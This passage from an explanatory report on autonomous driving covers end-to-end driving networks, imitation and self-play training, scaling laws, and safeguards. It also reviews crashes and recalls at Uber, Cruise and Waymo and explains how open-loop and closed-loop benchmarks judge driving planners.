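| 4 minutes | 2,400 | 576 | 2.4 |

The table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because *ε* in the last column is the error rate in situations the network's own driving leads to. These are more varied, so keeping *ε* at 1 in 10,000 takes more training.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell. They found the same effect in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that had only copied the expert often got stuck right up against one.

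On a road, *u* is small for some mistakes and large for others. A driver can correct a drift within a second but cannot undo pulling out in front of a lorry. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the drive, *u* is about as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of *T*. The 2020 paper proves that no method can avoid this without further assumptions, even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes. Letting a half-trained network make mistakes in traffic would also be reckless, which is one reason developers rely heavily on simulation.

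### Training the whole chain together

PilotNet only steered within a lane. City driving also requires the car to yield, overtake and wait, and a steering angle gives a network very little information for learning these skills. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, which joins perception, prediction and planning in one network but keeps them as recognisable parts.

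UniAD starts with the overhead map that BEVFormer makes from camera images. One part detects and tracks road users, and another marks lanes and crossings. A third forecasts several paths for each road user, and a fourth predicts which areas of the map road users will occupy. The planner then produces the car's path, given a simple command such as "turn left". The parts pass information along as queries, which are lists of learned numbers, one list for each road user or piece of road. A query can hold more information than a box with a position and a speed, such as some sign that a cyclist has glanced over their shoulder.

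In simplified form, joint training minimises a sum of losses:

*L* = *L*(tracking) + *L*(map) + *L*(motion) + *L*(occupancy) + *L*(planning)

The planning loss depends on the weights of the earlier parts, so training adjusts those too. When the parts are trained separately, a half-metre error in a parked car's position counts the same whether that car is on the far side of a junction or right beside the planned path. Including the planning loss makes the error beside the path count more. Hu's team first trained tracking and mapping, which gave the later parts usable inputs, and then trained the whole network together.

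UniAD doesn't rely on learning alone. While driving, it runs a separate calculation that looks for a path *τ* with a low value of

*λ*₁‖*τ* − *τ̂*‖² + *λ*₂ Σₜ *D*(*τ*ₜ)

where *τ̂* is the network's path, *D* is large near areas that the network expects to be occupied, and the two *λ*s set the balance. The first term holds the path close to the network's choice and the second pushes it away from other road users.

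The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point. But *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu's team tested it only in open loop, by comparing its proposed paths with recordings of human driving. Such a test can't reveal compounding error, because the recorded car follows the human's course whatever the network proposes.

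### Adding a language model

Networks that learn only from recordings of driving have trouble with rare scenes. Very few recordings may show a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash, but text and pictures on the internet include many police officers. Since about 2023, developers have tried to add knowledge from the internet through vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

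*EMMA* (2024) describes a Waymo research model, built on Google's Gemini, that extends this idea. EMMA takes in camera images and writes all its outputs as plain text, including the coordinates of the car's path, the positions of objects and the layout of the road. One model trained on several of these tasks did as well as models trained separately for each, and sometimes better.

The system in Waymo's taxis has a different structure. In Waymo's Foundation Model, the language model only supplements a faster network that handles immediate reactions. In training, corrections can pass back through the whole system, as in UniAD, but the system also outputs explicit objects and road features that other software can check. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teachers", a technique called distillation, and puts the students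 in the cars.

Other companies want systems with fewer explicit parts. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla's network, however, produces a path rather than steering commands.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes an explanation before it produces a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the model and a dataset that links driving decisions to their causes, such as slowing because a cyclist is about to pass a van. Software wrote most of the dataset's labels, with some human involvement. Alpamayo's language model generates the explanation, and a second network, the action expert, uses the language model's internal calculations to produce the path.

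The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out. In training, the program takes the recorded driving actions *a* and a list of random numbers *n*, and mixes them in a random proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*n* + *ta*

The network receives *z* and must output *a* − *n*, the direction from the noise towards the real actions. When driving, the car starts with pure noise and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction the network outputs, until it becomes a path. Different noise can lead to different paths, such as waiting behind the cyclist or passing. A network trained with squared error would tend to average the two.

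All this takes time, because a language model generates text one piece at a time and each piece has to go through every layer. Alpamayo's language model has 36 layers. As an invented example, if an explanation has 40 pieces and each takes a hundredth of a second, a car at 12 metres per second would travel nearly five metres before the explanation was complete, and the path would still have to be generated. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) changes the reasoning stage to reduce the delay, then finds that generating the path is the remaining bottleneck. Waymo considers vision-language models "too slow for real-time control" and says they lack spatial awareness, so it uses them for hints and leaves the immediate driving to the fast network.

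Written explanations may help an investigator, but they can be wrong about why the car acted as it did. NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo's text agree with its path. This agreement is useful, but the text "slowing for the cyclist" can match the path even if something else in the image made the network slow down.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human to copy. A program drives in a simulator and receives a reward *r* at each moment, positive for progress and negative for a collision, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total:

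*E*[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ]

The factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because the program's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, it gets practice at recovering from them that recordings don't provide.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a network trained this way without any human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and copies of the same small network control all of them. The reward covers reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each copy gets its own random weighting of these terms, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. A copy doesn't receive the others' weightings, so it has to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

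The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the driving cost less than $8,000. Most of it was uneventful, and the training program skipped up to 80% of the moments because the network could learn little from them. Some skills, such as merging three streams of traffic into one, became reliable only after 90 million kilometres or more.

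The finished network beat the previous best programs on three public benchmarks, even though each of those programs had been built for its benchmark. On one benchmark, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged that the network was at fault in five and could have avoided them. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the network's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

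Cusumano-Towner's team also reports that the network averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For reference, they mention that American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The two figures are not comparable. For the long test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to prioritise safety, so the network was driving among careful copies of itself. It also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, without cameras or a perception network that could make mistakes. The team acknowledges that the work took place entirely in simulation and largely left perception out.

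A program that learns by driving among copies of itself, and only maximises reward, may develop habits that human drivers don't expect. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as a main obstacle to using self-play on roads, and adds a reward for behaving as a model of human drivers would. Apple's result has also been hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on an attempt that used different software and aimed at eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its networks did not reach Gigaflow's performance, but the attempt changed the training in several ways, so it doesn't refute the original.

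Later work has started to use camera views again. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains networks on simulated camera views, and uses a form of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning because DAgger needs less experience to train a large network. Waymo combines the methods. It trains its driver with rewards and penalties in a learned simulator, and uses a separate model, the Critic, to find poor behaviour in the driver's performance on the road and in the simulator. Waymo then creates better alternatives to what the car did and adds them to the training data.

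### Does more data keep helping?

Developers of language models found that performance improves predictably as they increase computing power, model size and the amount of data. These relationships are called scaling laws. If driving follows similar laws, a company can estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models that Waymo trained on recordings from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by its human safety drivers. By comparison, Wayve trained GAIA-1, a model that generates driving video, on 4,700 hours. Waymo's models use five seconds of history to predict the paths of up to eight road users at once over the next eleven seconds. They build each path from a fixed set of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed vocabulary.

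The loss fell with the computing power *C* used in training, roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞

where *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows, and *L*∞ is a floor. The best model size grew in proportion to *C* to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing power, then, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. This is convenient for a car, where a small model means less delay, but it means the models need a great deal of driving data for their size.

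Recordings of other people's driving can supply some of the training examples. Models trained to predict only the paths of nearby traffic still learned to forecast the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observed driving trained the models as well as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's staff.

To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, the researchers put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. The number of failures also fell as computing power rose. Several earlier studies had found that good open-loop scores did not lead to good closed-loop driving. Baniodeh's team says the results differ because the earlier studies compared models of different designs, while its own study changed only the models' scale.

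A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The result therefore shows that larger models drive more like Waymo's staff, but it doesn't give a crash rate. It also doesn't show that the improvement will continue, because the curve was already flattening and the largest computing budget was little more than a hundred times the smallest. The floor may reflect unpredictability in traffic that no model could remove. It may also come from the limited data, or from the simplified description of the scene that these models received instead of camera images.

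### What stays outside the network

Developers add safeguards even to a network that drives well, to limit the damage when the network is wrong. One safeguard is a check on the proposed path, which can be very simple. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 12 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), so a rule can reject any path that leaves less than 12 metres behind a stopped van. An engineer can test this rule thoroughly, which is impossible for a network with millions of weights.

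Waymo calls the layer that checks its proposed paths a "hard backstop", but also says that the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It may catch more dangers than simple rules would, but be harder to verify. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the objects and road features from the Foundation Model make this checking possible. If the model missed a cyclist, a check that relied on its list of objects could miss the cyclist too.

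When a driverless car can't continue, it must still drive itself to a safe stop, which is often difficult. To pull onto a shoulder, it has to find the shoulder and a gap in the traffic, perhaps when the sensor it needs for this has just failed. Stopping in the lane is easier, but on a fast road it creates a new hazard.

A car that stops or hesitates can request human help. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. In one of SAE's examples of assistance, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. An assistant can also suggest a way round roadworks. Waymo's remote staff give this kind of advice.

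Remote staff can't prevent a crash that is about to happen. Even if the images arrive, a person understands them and the answer returns within two seconds, a car moving at 12 metres per second has travelled 24 metres. The car also has to detect that it needs help, and it may not send a request if its network has classified a closed lane as open with high confidence. The number of staff is also limited. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that answers came late, and the company acknowledged that the waiting cars had added to congestion.

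### Arguing that such a car is safe

PilotNet's developers made the basic case for end-to-end driving in 2016. They argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because they are easy to understand, and that a system that excels at them may not drive best. Training on the final result lets the network keep whatever information helps it drive. Hu and colleagues add that errors accumulate when separate parts pass their results along. Waymo's own research gives the case for end-to-end driving some support, since Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the simplified scene description limited their models' performance.

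The main objection is that faults are hard to find. Suppose a car passes too close to the cyclist beside the van. If the car keeps a list of objects and forecasts, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was missing, was in the wrong place, or was given too low a probability of swerving, then fix and test that part. If the network produces only a steering command, the engineer has only that command and millions of weights to examine. Hu and colleagues consider this direct design inadequate for safety guarantees in busy cities. Srikanth Thirumalai, head of onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end designs and found them not safe enough for a service of its size. He also noted that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't be refreshed like a web page.

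Waymo gave no figures for this comparison, and its rivals have not published a like-for-like test either. As Axios observed, Waymo's proposed standard also favours the company with the longest record. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo trains its own system end to end and rejects only networks without intermediate outputs that people can inspect.

Waymo has the stronger argument here for a driverless car, which has no driver to correct a bad path. UniAD showed that a jointly trained network can still produce a readable list of objects, so a developer loses little by keeping the list. However, a network can list a cyclist in the right place and still choose a path that hits her, unless a separate check compares the path with the list before the car moves.

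## Why do these systems fail?

When a self-driving car crashes or goes where it shouldn't, a neural network's mistake is often only part of the cause. Engineers decide what the car does when the network is wrong, and managers decide who watches the car and when it is ready for public roads. Failures at Uber, Cruise and Waymo show how these decisions can make a network's mistake more dangerous.

### What a network can get wrong

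Rare scenes are hard to learn because training lowers the average loss, and one example in a million barely affects that average. If the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to the right answer in that example, the loss there is 6.9, but this adds only 0.0000069 to the average.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes a 2023 error that probably came from a shortage of training examples, though the report doesn't state the cause. In rare circumstances, the company's driverless taxis could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles, such as buses with a joint in the middle, would move. After one collision, Cruise updated every affected car by March 25 and determined that the scenario would not recur.

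The mix of situations can also change after training. If *p*(*c*) is the share of decisions a car makes in condition *c*, and *e*(*c*) is the network's error rate in that condition, the overall error rate is

*E* = Σ *p*(*c*) *e*(*c*)

A network's overall error rate depends on the mix of driving conditions. Suppose a network makes one error per 100,000 decisions on open road and one per 100 in roadworks. If roadworks account for 0.01% of its decisions, it makes about 1.1 errors per 100,000 overall. If they account for 1%, the same network makes about 11. Pomerleau's first van was an extreme case, because he trained its network on drawn roads and then used it on a real one. A taxi company changes the mix whenever it enters a new city or starts using freeways.

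Networks can also assign a high probability to a category when an object is unlike anything in their training data. A classifier usually turns its raw scores into probabilities much as Philion and Fidler's planner did with path costs, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if the object fits none of the categories. With three categories and scores of 4, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.96. Training does not determine what scores an unfamiliar object will receive, so one of them may be high by accident. Adding a category for unknown objects helps only if the network learns when to use it.

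The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a category for unknown objects. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report by federal investigators at the NTSB, the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments, but never a pedestrian. Each time, it planned as if the current label were certain. The overconfidence may therefore have been as much in the software that used the labels as in the classifier.

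A network can also fail because it learns a sign of the right action instead of the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the human driver brakes for a pedestrian. A network trained on these recordings can predict braking very well from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking. The researchers tested this idea on video games and simple control tasks by including the previous action in the networks' inputs. These networks matched the recordings well but performed worse than networks without that information. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. Instead, the researchers trained a network that could work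 with different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting it act or by asking an expert.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found a similar fault in simulated driving. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary the next moment, so their networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and then failed to start again.

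Small changes to an image can also change how a network classifies it. The network combines contributions from many thousands of pixels, and slight changes can have a large effect if they all push its scores in the same direction. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a research classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The experiment doesn't show that a commercial car would run the sign, since the car could also use a map and other sensors. Such changes can also happen unintentionally. In Tempe, the label alternated several times in about a second as the woman walked across the road.

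Fixing one of these faults can create others, because the same weights handle many situations. If an update corrects 80 of 100 known failures but makes the car fail in 0.1% of a million situations it used to handle well, it adds 1,000 failures. Hand-written rules involve similar trade-offs. Uber made its software wait before braking in an emergency so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking, but the delay made real emergencies more dangerous. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that braking unexpectedly is also a hazard, because a vehicle following closely could hit the car from behind.

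### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's own records show what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
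| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

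The wrong labels did so much harm because of how Uber had designed the rest of the software. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving. When a label stayed the same, the software treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they met them.

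The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a second. Uber intended this pause to let the software check for a false alarm or the operator take over, but the car did not warn the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

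Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. After *t* seconds at a build-up rate *j*, a car has lost

Δ*v* = ½*jt*²

Under that limit, the car could have lost 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, in 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 metres per second cubed. With the same maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car could then have lost about 16 mph in the same time.

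The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

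That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But Uber had made this inattention more likely by cutting the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Its managers seldom reviewed video from the cameras inside the cars. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

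Uber changed nearly all of this before it resumed tests in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two people. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. The road tests were much easier, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Uber sold the division in 2020 without ever running a driverless service or testing the fixes at scale in ordinary city traffic.

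### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent of what happened next.

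The taxi's first impact with her was probably unavoidable. To miss her, it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software was tracking both of them, but it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent counted this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, but judged that a reasonable human driver would not have avoided her either.

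The taxi stopped, with the woman underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her along.

The software no longer had her correct position and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. A camera on the left side showed her legs, which the software briefly detected but did not track. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

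The car lost track of the woman's position because of a perception error, but Cruise's engineers had also chosen a response that depended on getting that position right. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump because it clears the road, but after a collision with a person, the car should stay still unless it knows where that person is. Exponent observed that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff could see the scene, but according to the notes of a later company interview, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over".

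Cruise's managers then made matters worse by not mentioning the dragging in meetings with officials, though more than 100 employees knew about it by the next morning. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in the meetings, but in three of them poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the crash.

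Cruise also had to file written reports under the Standing General Order, a 2021 federal order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports and first described it in a report on November 3. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty.

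Investigators disagree about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report leaves out. Stronger evidence than the law firm's finding came in November 2024, when Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Cruise paid $500,000 and prosecutors deferred the case, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's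 Office, Northern District of California).

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that without an update, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance is about 39% if they happen once every 10 million miles and about 5% if they happen once every 100 million, so the higher rate is more plausible. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before the driverless cars had returned, so nobody found out whether the fix worked in service.

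### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it signals that the children are clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around the front of such a bus. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

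The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between August and late November. During one pass, a child was still in the road. Five of the 19 passes happened in November, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools while buses were loading and unloading, but the company declined. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for the fault and said it had already installed the remedy.

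The passes continued into January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Investigators found that in one case, the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

When a car stopped for a bus and then drove on, it had detected some reason to stop, so the mistake was probably in judging when it could leave. A car can leave a red light or a stop sign after a short wait or when there is a clear gap, but it may have to stop much longer for a bus. The remote assistant's wrong answer was an operational failure. Continuing to drive near the buses after the first update failed was a management decision, and it exposed children to a fault Waymo already knew about.

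### Waymo and closed freeways

Waymo has also had difficulty making a fix last on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after they entered closed construction zones in more than a dozen incidents. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company was updating the software and had paused freeway rides. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News).

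The problem came back after freeway rides resumed, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That was one of the two incidents behind California's November 11 ban on Waymo's freeway driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order also covers driverless testing.

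The cars' behaviour doesn't show which part of the software failed. A car may miss the cones, or it may detect them and still choose a path between them. The map may also be at fault, since it shows the lane as it was before the closure. When three cars enter the same closure, the likely explanation is a shared software fault, which can send one car after another into the same danger. People work on foot in these zones and have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

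Ten days after the ban, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second fault resembles the one with school buses, because in both cases the car had to stay stopped until a person or another vehicle signaled that it could go.

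*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes 11 times and will stay off freeways until Waymo has a final fix. Keeping them off freeways is cruder than a software update, but it works even if the network cannot recognise a closure. Waymo's mistake was to end its earlier pause before it had a lasting fix.

### How failures come to light

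Crash reports reveal some of these faults. NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after two reports under the Standing General Order and two public accounts of cars moving towards people in crosswalks. It had begun investigating hard braking in December 2022, also based on Cruise's reports, but the recall for unexpected braking did not come until 2024. Reports under the order have also provided evidence for investigations of Tesla's supervised system.

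A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything may never appear in a crash report. The Austin violations became known because the buses had cameras, and a Waymo's attempt to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 became known through a widely shared video. Companies have much better evidence in their own recordings, but they have to look for the right behaviour. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

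Recall reports are little help to outsiders judging a repair. The three Cruise reports cover articulated vehicles, unexpected braking, and pulling over after a collision (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*). All three have only "NR" in the space for describing the cause. Without the cause, an outside engineer cannot tell whether an update removes the fault or only prevents the one situation that exposed it.

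## What can testing show before a car carries the public?

Waymo's freeway repairs failed on public roads. Developers try to find such faults earlier, but ordinary test drives miss most of them because dangerous situations are rare. Much of the testing therefore uses recorded drives and simulators.

### Scoring a path against a recording

UniAD's developers tested it in open loop on nuScenes, scoring its planned paths by their distance from the path the human driver took. Two groups soon showed that such a score can be a poor measure of how well a system drives.

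*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained without camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers, which gave the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned positions over the next three seconds were off by 0.29 metres on average, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD and 0.37 metres for VAD, another camera-based planner.

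The small network did well because cars mostly carry on as they are. On a straight road, if a planner assumes constant speed and the car in fact accelerates at *a*, the planner's error after *t* seconds is

½ |*a*| *t*²

A car that accelerates gently, at 0.2 metres per second squared, travels 0.9 metres further in three seconds than it would at constant speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving. They tested the rule "go straight at the current speed", and its average error was 0.83 metres, smaller than UniAD's. When UniAD also received data on the car's own motion, its error fell to 0.46 metres.

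The researchers then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its paths hardly got worse. When they told it that the car was moving at 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. VAD had learned a shortcut, much like using the dashboard light to predict braking, and that shortcut improved its open-loop score.

Collision scores were not much better at telling planners apart. Zhai's network had a collision rate of 0.19% against VAD's 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. The usual method also divides the road into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that it registered collisions in about 2% of the paths that human drivers had taken without hitting anything. Li and colleagues added a measure of how often a path crosses the edge of the road. The constant-speed rule's paths crossed it in 8.6% of cases and those of UniAD, without the motion data, in 1.9%,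 so the cameras were useful in a way the standard scores had not shown.

### Benchmarks in which the car's actions matter

In a closed-loop test, the car's movements determine what it meets next, so errors can compound. Bench2Drive runs such tests on 220 short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its driving score is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

where *N* is the number of routes, *R*ᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and each *p*ᵢⱼ is a penalty for one offence. A car that finishes a route but hits a vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes without any offence.

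NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It takes real scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, and keeps those in which nobody could work out the driver's path just by extending the past motion (*FlowR2A*, 2026). The planner proposes one path, and the simulator moves the car along it for four seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the score as

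*S* = *N* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*C*)/12

*N* measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and *D* measures whether it stays on the road. A serious failure in either reduces the whole score to zero. *P* measures progress, *T* the time left before a possible collision, and *C* comfort.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from both benchmarks. Distance from the human's path predicted closed-loop driving poorly. Of seven planners, UniAD planned paths closest to the human's but had the second-lowest driving score. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, too, the best open-loop planner did badly in closed loop. NAVSIM's score predicted closed-loop driving much better. For eight planners, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. The table shows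 four of the eight.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |

SparseDriveV2 had the best driving score that Wang's team had found by spring 2026, about two points ahead of another planner, DiffRefiner. But a planner's score can vary by about five points from one run to the next, so the order at the top is uncertain.

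SafeDrive did much better on NAVSIM than on Bench2Drive. Wang's team blames excessive caution, which loses points for slow driving. This doesn't quite explain the gap, because the version of the driving score used in this comparison leaves out slow driving, as the team explains earlier in the paper. The team also suggests that small delays build up over routes lasting several minutes. But the routes are only about 150 metres long, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), and a car at 12 metres per second covers that in about 13 seconds.

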